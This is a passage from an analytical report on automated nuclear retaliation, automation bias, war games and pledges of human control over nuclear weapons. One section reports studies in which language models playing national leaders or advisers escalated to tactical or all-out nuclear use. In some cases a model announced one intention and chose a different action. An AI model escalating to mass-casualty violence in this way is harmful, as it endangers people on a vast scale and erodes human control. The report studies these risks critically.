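The gap between MPs and the public is also unusual. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects in elites and ordinary people, and in almost 90 per cent of them the two groups did not differ in how strongly they responded. But researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear questions. The MPs also read both versions, so they may have wanted their answers to look consistent.

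In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called the changes of 9 to 13 points they had found "meaningful but modest". They stressed that many people did not change their views, and that the MPs' disbelief may mean automated threats are hard to make credible. They now put the increase in the public's belief at over 13 points, in a sample of more than 1,000. That increase is probably the 2024 figure.

### From an invasion to a first strike

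The Estonia experiment is about an aggressor who wants to keep conquered territory, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want a machine to deter a nuclear first strike. The formula given earlier for an enemy's expectations helps to connect the two, with *h* as the chance that people would launch and *q* as the chance that a working machine is on. Turned round, it shows how far participants believed in the machine:

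*q = increase in the expected chance of a launch ÷ (1 − h)*

For the MPs, *q*, the implied chance that the machine would fire when Putin would not, is 0.6 ÷ 61.5, or about 1 per cent, although they had just read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was on. Perhaps they doubted that it would work, or expected Putin to switch it off in time. The public thought it more likely to fire. Assuming their estimate for the non-automated threat averaged around 50 per cent, the 12.3-point difference gives a *q* of about 25 per cent.

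An attacker planning a first strike probably starts from a higher *h*. A *q* of 25 per cent adds about one point if *h* is 95 per cent and 15 points if it is 40 per cent, the two values used earlier. The experiment therefore gives some support to automated retaliation for a state whose ability to reply is in real doubt, and almost none for the United States. This extrapolates from one scenario to another, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave first strikes to future research.

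A real enemy would also be less sure than the participants that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz left this uncertainty out so that they could compare strong versions of both threats.

The wording also makes it harder to isolate the effect of automation. In the automated version, Putin makes an additional public announcement and his government has switched on a working system. Some readers may have thought this showed he was more serious, which is different from believing that he had given up control. A version in which Putin took an equally visible step that left him in charge, such as moving warheads to their launchers, would separate these two effects.

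The experiment measures how the target of a threat reacts, so it can't show whether any government would want such a system. A leader who read the results would have to weigh a moderate gain in bargaining power against a risk of accidental war. The survey recorded only participants' guesses about that risk.

### Whether people question a machine

Most opponents of automated retaliation would keep a person in charge and let software advise. The safety of that arrangement depends on the person's willingness to reject bad advice, which automation bias could weaken.

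In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds and ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. A note described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. The recommendations were randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

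Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants also relied more on an adviser who had undergone extensive testing, and those who had done well during practice relied less on advice in general.

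Participants were sometimes right to change their answers, because the advice was often correct. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Warning officers are much better at their job than these participants were at the task, so results from people with military training are more useful.

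Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9 per cent. The estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent when the analysis counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences between the groups. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group did so at nearly the same rate for both.

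Training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The surveys took place three years apart, and cadets who expect to use such tools in combat have reasons to be careful apart from their training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much more common error than excessive trust. This figure looks too high. They meant to count only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 1,592 such rounds for the public. But 702 people each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which gives only about 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not the AI contradicted the participant. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so anyone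 who kept a correct first answer in those rounds would count as having rejected good advice.

Distrust of machine advice can still cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov

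Identifying aircraft is very different from judging a nuclear warning. A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to the nuclear case by putting 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted his computer's warning in 1983.

Each participant went through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to review 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea was about to launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Some participants worked without advice, while others also saw a risk assessment that the researcher had written but attributed to an AI system. The assessments were right in all four early crises for one of the groups with advice and included one obvious mistake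 for the other.

In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The results were:

| Group | Share who launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

In this test, advice from an apparently reliable machine more than tripled the number of people who started a nuclear war on weak evidence. About two thirds of the people who received this advice still refused to launch, whereas an automated system with a launch threshold below 67 per cent would have launched every time.

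A single visible mistake was enough to remove the effect. Petrov, too, had reasons to distrust his new satellites. A warning system that has worked well for years gives its operators no such reason, and a review of earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better machine will therefore give fewer false warnings, but people may catch a smaller share of them:

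*mistaken launches = false warnings × share that people act on*

Suppose an upgrade cuts false warnings to a tenth of their former number, but people trust the system more and act on 31.4 per cent of false warnings instead of 9.1 per cent. Mistaken launches would then fall only to about a third of their former number. The upgrade would still be worth having, and exercises with deliberate system failures might preserve more of its benefit.

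The researcher also gave the crises to two now outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may behave differently, but the result bears on Depp and Scharre's idea of requiring two independent algorithms to agree, because a second program that reads the first one's output may repeat its mistake.

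The evidence is thin. The percentages imply only about 11 launches in the group with the reliable AI and three or four in each of the others. Sixty-eight per cent of the participants had no significant relevant expertise, and all participants knew that nobody would die. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to a confident adviser of any kind. They were also deciding whether to strike first, not whether to retaliate against missiles already in the air.

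### The missing test of time pressure

The argument about compressed decision time suggests that people rely on machines more as the deadline gets shorter. None of these experiments tests that properly, because participants in the Petrov-style experiment all had the same 105 seconds, and those who read about Estonia were not making a decision under a deadline.

Horowitz and Kahn used time limits of ten and seven seconds, but the seven-second rounds were also harder because the pictures hid more of the aircraft, and they always came after the easier rounds. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but the separate effects of the shorter time limit, the pictures and fatigue cannot be determined. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to measure them, because they considered the effects of task difficulty and time pressure well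 established by earlier research, much of it from fields such as medicine and aviation.

That research makes the expected effect plausible, but routine decisions by pilots and doctors are poor guides to how large it would be in a nuclear crisis. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give all participants the same indicators and the same wrong advice, and randomly assign them two, six or ten minutes to decide. They could also let participants choose whether to decide for themselves or hand the decision to the machine, which would show whether a short deadline makes people want automation as well as advice.

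### What specialists expect

In *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt report a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. They conclude that new technologies increase nuclear risk and destabilise deterrence, but could create openings for disarmament. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the experts surveyed thought technologies such as AI make inadvertent escalation more likely.

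The experts ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive technology for nuclear security, ahead of cyber weapons. In a 2020 commentary for the European Leadership Network, the researchers explained that the experts worried most that these missiles would leave a target much less time to receive a warning, interpret it and respond. Many specialists therefore shared the belief behind Lowther and McGiffin's argument, whether or not they agreed with the remedy.

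The number of specialists behind that ranking is unclear. The commentary gives 400, and VCDNP's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), a summary of a talk at a disarmament centre in Vienna, gives 427. These larger numbers may count everyone the researchers invited. If so, about one in five replied, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

The experts also answered before Tracy and Wright published their flight-time calculations in 2021, which found only a modest time saving at intercontinental range. Experts have no experience of how leaders would behave under such a deadline. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) recall what Alain Enthoven, a civilian strategist at RAND, is supposed to have told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The survey is better evidence of what advisers are likely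 to tell governments. A government that believes it is running out of time may act on that belief even if the calculations contradict it.

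## War games and simulated nuclear crises

In a war game, people act as a government for several hours and have to agree on a plan. They can also propose measures that no questionnaire lists, so researchers can see whether a frightened team proposes automation without prompting.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the game closest to this question, played by 580 people in 115 teams. The players, about 71 per cent of them American, ranged from students to a former head of state. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power disputing a border region with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State".

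Most teams played two scenarios in about three hours. In the less serious scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a region, declares the region its own and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the more serious one, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams chose actions from a list of 16 and described their plan in their own words. They had no live opponent, so they all reacted to the same events.

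Only the cyber situation differed between teams. Some had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a "vulnerability", which meant Other State could probably do the same to them. The researchers randomly assigned teams to have both, one or neither.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the graver scenario |
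|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more severe one, 9 per cent did, only about ten teams, and all of them had the exploit.

The teams with vulnerable command systems did not strike first, although many theorists had expected a state in that position to do so. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the graver one thought it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Confidence was more dangerous than fear. In the graver scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack Other State's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system.

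### Machines or commanders?

The vulnerability did lead teams to loosen control over their own weapons. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation or even to automation. They don't give a number or separate the two, so the game can't show how often players preferred a machine to a commander. The plans they quote are some help:

- One team would let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and would tell Other State so.
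- Another would announce that every nuclear site, submarines included, had authority to launch if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- A third would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces".
- A fourth would protect the command system "by disabling to bring to an autonomous level".

Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to take the human out of the loop, but the wording of the four plans supports this only weakly. The first plan is plainly predelegation, and the second probably is too, since a submarine has a crew. "Dead hand orders" could be standing orders to officers, and an "autonomous" missile base could be one whose crew acts without orders from the capital. None of the plans clearly describes a computer that decides to launch. The game is good evidence that people who expect to lose contact with their forces want to move authority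 away from the centre, as real governments have done, but much weaker evidence that they want to give that authority to software.

The game also provides little evidence about the fear of fast missiles, because nothing in it shortened the time for deciding. Its results bear on the fear of decapitation, since the vulnerability threatened to stop launch orders from getting through.

Some players looked for other remedies. Several teams planned to patch the flaw, although according to their instructions it was unclear how to mitigate it, and one player wanted to return to analogue equipment. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more links and fewer central hubs, partly because an attacker who doubts that a hack will work has less reason to try it.

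The teams' plans look more dangerous when considered together. In the graver scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the vulnerability. About 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered a cyberattack on nuclear command one of the less escalatory options because it was covert and hard to trace. But it would have started a nuclear war if used against the team that had told its commanders to retaliate for such an attack. The players could not discover this because no team faced another team's plan. An attacker could make the same mistake with North Korea, whose 2022 law provides for automatic strikes.

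The players risked nothing real, and the cyber weapon was deliberately more powerful than a real one is likely to be. But the players seem to have paid attention. In an online version of the game, 97.5 per cent of participants correctly answered a check on whether they had understood the scenario, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same material as a survey.

### When machines set the pace

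RAND ran a war game in which military machines acted faster than their owners could follow. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in an imagined future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. In the game, the fighting escalated until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game".

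In Wong's account, the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. According to RAND's summary, players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This follows Schelling's logic of commitment. The summary adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

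The conflict was conventional, and RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can show one way that fast machines might start a wider war, but not how likely that is.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a nuclear state whose ally was under threat from a rival, and the rival's moves were scripted. Only one of the two groups knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government.

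The players' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly between the groups. CSIS takes this as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the test was weak. With about 15 players per group, it was likely to detect only a difference at least roughly as large as the normal spread between players.

One difference was statistically significant. After heavy conventional strikes on early-warning radars and other targets, players who knew about the rival's AI responded with limited attacks, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response. Secrecy about military AI may therefore make a conflict more violent even if nobody has automated a nuclear launch.

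In the discussions, some players who knew about the rival's AI wanted to attack the part of its network that supports decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. But the rival could easily see this as an attempt to cut its leaders off from their forces. Other players worried that the algorithm would give the rival worse advice if it stopped receiving new data.

The Nuclear Biscuit is one of the few games that put people under a deadline like a president's. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt developed the virtual-reality simulation with Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The participant plays the president during a reported missile attack. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the participant has 15 minutes to respond, and the retaliatory options would kill from 5 million to 45 million people.

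The options presented can affect the choice. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that when people in such experiments see an explicit option not to launch, many take it, but when it is missing, most choose some form of retaliation. This complicates the case for having a president choose quickly from prepared options, or approve them in advance for a machine to apply.

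### Language models as heads of state

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues started this work with five models in invented conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises their findings that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

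The most detailed study since then is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

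At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

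Of the three events in the last column, only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear step, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18 per cent of those that crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

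Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring rewarded escalation and penalized concessions. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a war, which would count against the theory that automation deters by making threats more credible. When Claude played itself, each side's threats were credible to the other, yet the game reached the nuclear level by turn four and ended by turn seven. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the threats were just as credible, but the game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one such game for each model, the rapid escalation in Claude's game could reflect the model more than the credibility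 of the threats.

### What the deadline changed

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Claude escalated to about the same level in both kinds of game, but against other models it won all its open-ended games and only a third of those with a deadline, partly because it kept predicting that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

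In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 warned in its turn 13 assessment that "time pressure" could push its judgement towards worst-case interpretations. Six turns later it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2's change is based on a small number of games, one in six against eight in eight if self-play counts twice. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce such a gap only about three times in a thousand. A bigger problem is that Payne wrote the deadlines into particular stories instead of playing each story with and without a deadline. The deadline games included a feared first strike and a fight for a regime's survival, which might have led to more nuclear use anyway.

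The deadline also differed from the one a president faces. It limited the number of turns, and the side that was behind when they ran out lost. GPT-5.2 went through the same reasoning steps in each turn as in the open-ended games, so it had no less opportunity to think, but waiting now meant certain defeat. The nearest real equivalent is the pressure to fire silo missiles before the enemy destroys them. Payne's result suggests that such pressure can overcome a model's usual restraint, but it does not show how well a model or a person judges a doubtful warning with two minutes left instead of ten.

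A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), better isolates a related kind of pressure. It gave eight models the same crises with and without two added sentences, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest increase. The change was not statistically significant for five of the eight models. These effects are far smaller than the swing in Payne's games, but the benchmark used single questions instead of full games and a statement about survival instead of a deadline.

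### One model, three results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 studies, so comparing them can show how much depends on the test. Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend one of five actions in each of 76 crises, with different countries in the leading role. The third study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), had models advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt left out civilians and morality, and described a scenario in which the leadership expected to win and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory.

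| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a long crisis | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on striking a defenceless opponent | 93 to 100% of runs |

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which explains part of the gap between the first two rows. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its turns would use them at least once in roughly a quarter of games that long. The rest of the gap must come from the scenarios, the scoring and the opponents. A claim that GPT-5.2 is willing or unwilling to use nuclear weapons therefore means little without a description of the test.

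The wording of the prompt affects other models too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's contest easily, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. The military situation was the same in every case. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

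Models often answer the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, changing the order of the options each time. The five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), which may partly reflect real differences in policy.

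This is an indirect criticism of Payne's study, which has only a few games for each combination of models and scenario. Some of a model's apparent strategic personality in that study may be due to chance in a single run. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer versions of the models may behave differently.

### Are models more warlike than people?

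It is tempting to set Payne's 95 per cent beside the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider's graver scenario. The figures aren't comparable. A human team made one plan, while two models made about 31 choices between them in an average game. If every choice had carried a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, then:

*share of games with nuclear use = 1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent*

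The match is a coincidence. It shows that the difference in length alone could produce a gap of this size, not that the models were as restrained as the people. The aims also differed, since most human teams wanted to restore the status quo and nobody was scoring them.

A fair comparison of models and national-security experts gives both the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues have not collected human answers to their own questions and leave that for later work.

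The written reasoning shows more clearly how human players and language models differ. Schneider's players called nuclear use "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and one reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team for pushing to use the arsenal. Payne found that Claude and Gemini discussed tactical nuclear strikes as ordinary tools, though GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. The models treated all-out war, not the first nuclear explosion, as the line to avoid. In Touchent's study, however, moral language appeared without prompting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom launched when its reasoning included such language. Human judgment was also flawed, though, as the teams trusted their cyber weapon far more than its description justified.

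These models played leaders or advisers, who decide how far to go in a dispute. An automated retaliation system instead has to establish whether an attack is real and then carry out a response chosen in advance. To test a model for that job, researchers would have to give it conflicting sensor data from real and false attacks and count how often it missed a real attack or accepted a false one. Engineers would have little reason to use a language model to carry out the response, since a simple written rule gives the same answer every time.

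The instability matters more when such models give advice, which is how governments are more likely to use them. Staff could ask the software the same question many times at once and check whether the answers agreed. If they didn't, a person would have to decide before the deadline.

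## Pledges of human control and what officials say about speed

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these promises sets a minimum time for a person to make the decision. A government short of time could therefore keep its promise and still leave its leader with little to do except approve what a computer recommends.

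### What each government has promised

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similarly worded commitment that year. The three governments repeated it at the UN on 31 October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), pledging "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The United States thus renewed the pledge under Donald Trump, who had returned to office nine months earlier.

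This pledge covers a leader's choice and the steps that carry it out. The word "informing" extends it to the work of telling the leader whether an attack is under way.

China's commitment is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision but not the warning before it or the transmission of the order afterwards. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, repeats the phrase. In September 2024, 60 countries had endorsed human control at a conference on military AI in Seoul. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United States, Britain and France signed, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American group that campaigns on AI risk.

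Russia has made no equivalent pledge. The News International reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, asked both China and Russia to state that only humans would make decisions on nuclear use. China gave a version of this statement six months later. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for its president but contains no promise about machines. Russia may find such a promise awkward to word because of Perimeter, which the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 was still in service.

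In an analysis, the Russian International Affairs Council, a research body in Moscow, reports that the Russian armed forces use or plan to use AI to improve missile warning and make their nuclear control links more durable. The Council says that outside restrictions are hard to discuss under these conditions, and that the line between AI that supports decisions and AI built into weapons is extremely important. Russia has less warning of American submarine missiles than the United States has of Russian ones, so it has a stronger reason to keep open the option of letting a computer launch, though none of this is evidence that it intends to do so.

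### American law

Congress has considered a ban but adopted only a statement of policy. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This approach is softer because the section sets no penalty and does not block any spending. The section also focuses mainly on carrying out the decision, while most of the danger described in earlier sections lies in the warning that leads to it.

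### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged the nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

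On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six nuclear states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear state voted in favour.

The American, British and French governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They had a point, because the text mentions benefits only for disarmament and the risk reduction that supports it, and leaves out better missile warning. Switzerland made a similar criticism but still voted in favour, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). This objection therefore doesn't fully explain a vote against the text.

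Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. They summarise the reasons other nuclear states gave:

- Russia thought the subject premature for the Assembly, because the nuclear states had not yet discussed it among themselves.
- China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, although it abstained.
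- Pakistan wanted the text to cover nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and to recognise that states manage and disclose their systems differently.

Russia's position is harder to accept because the nuclear states are not holding that discussion. The Future of Life Institute noted in early 2025 that a dialogue on nuclear risk among experts and young scholars, sponsored by all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, did not cover AI.

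The United States also changed its vote on a broader resolution about military AI, which it had supported in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States reaffirmed its own pledge of human control that autumn, so it objected to international rules more than to the principle of human control.

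That broader resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on AI in the military domain, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The meeting was an informal exchange of views, not a negotiation. Resolution 80/23 separately placed AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. When Mexico introduced the text, it assured other governments that it was not proposing a new mechanism or process, according to a transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

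### What the wording permits

Three arrangements would test these promises. A president could approve launch rules in advance for a machine to apply, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A person could have two minutes to confirm a machine's recommendation. Or a government could switch on an automatic launch system only during a crisis. The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

| Text | Rules approved in advance, applied by a machine | Two minutes to confirm a recommendation | Automatic system switched on in a crisis |
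|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |
| American, British and French pledge | Excluded | Allowed, if people also take part in the warning | Excluded |
| American law, 2024 | Excluded, unless crews still act to launch | Allowed | Excluded, unless crews still act to launch |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Probably excluded | Allowed | Probably excluded |

The US–China statement is the weakest because it doesn't specify when a person must decide. If a president approves a list of responses in January and a machine applies it in June, a lawyer could argue that the machine is only carrying out the president's decision. The same argument applies to a leader who switches on an automatic system during a crisis.

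A machine that assessed an attack and directed the forces by itself would break the American, British and French pledge, because it would be informing and executing the decision to use nuclear weapons without human involvement. The pledge makes no exception for a crisis. Britain went further on this point in 2022, promising to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times".

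Section 1638 of the American law does not rule out a system in which a computer recognises an attack, picks the response the president approved months earlier and sends the order to missile crews, who then turn their keys. The crews would supply the "positive human actions", but they could not judge whether the attack was real. The broader American pledge excludes this arrangement, but a president could withdraw that pledge without asking Congress.

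The meaning of the UN wording depends on what counts as "initiating" a decision. A defender of the advance rules could argue that the president had initiated it. The demand for human oversight makes that harder to argue, so "probably" seems the right verdict. Switzerland complained that the text does not address the special features of human control over nuclear weapons, and this ambiguity supports the complaint.

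All four texts allow the two-minute confirmation, which is also the arrangement that time pressure is most likely to produce. Given the average time assumed earlier for resolving an alarm, about half of alarms would still be unresolved after two minutes, so the person would often be confirming an alarm that nobody had yet verified. Participants in the experiment modelled on Petrov's situation had almost two minutes, and bad advice from a reliable system still misled many of them.

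The texts also leave open what happens if the person doesn't answer. A system that launches unless someone vetoes it in time still includes a human, and a government under pressure might describe that as human control. But if the leader is asleep or dead, the system retaliates automatically after a short delay. The American, British and French pledge is the hardest to reconcile with such a system, because someone who never responded has not been involved.

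Another gap concerns non-nuclear weapons. *Left of launch* is military jargon for stopping a missile before it is launched, by cyberattack, sabotage or a conventional strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is building AI into systems that predict launches and identify targets it could attack to prevent them. Such an attack would not use nuclear weapons, so the four texts don't require a person to decide on it. But the targeted country could lose missiles or command links, with very little time to work out what was happening.

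### What commanders say about AI and time

U.S. Strategic Command presents AI mainly as a way to handle information faster. In October 2024 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Cotton also said that AI must never make the decision for people, and told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping it under human authority. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the 2024 and 2026 statements in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

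Kimball, who directs the association, replies that faster processing is attractive because it speeds up operations, and that this speed may endanger human oversight. In Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly expressed a similar concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", whereas supporters expect it to lengthen them.

The disagreement is partly about the term "decision advantage". It usually means deciding sooner or better than an opponent, which is different from having longer to think. A simple sum separates the two:

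*change in decision time = minutes saved by faster processing − minutes by which the deadline moves forward*

Once missiles are in the air, the second term is close to zero, because their flight time doesn't depend on the defender's software. Strategic Command is right that faster processing could give a president a few more minutes in this phase, as the launch timetable showed.

Before a launch, people set the deadline for a decision and can change it. If both sides process intelligence in half the time and each expects the other to act on it at once, neither gains time to think. AI that helps one side find mobile launchers also gives the other side a reason to fire the missiles on them sooner. Kimball's argument is stronger before a launch, a period that may last days or weeks and in which a government is more likely to be able to avoid a war.

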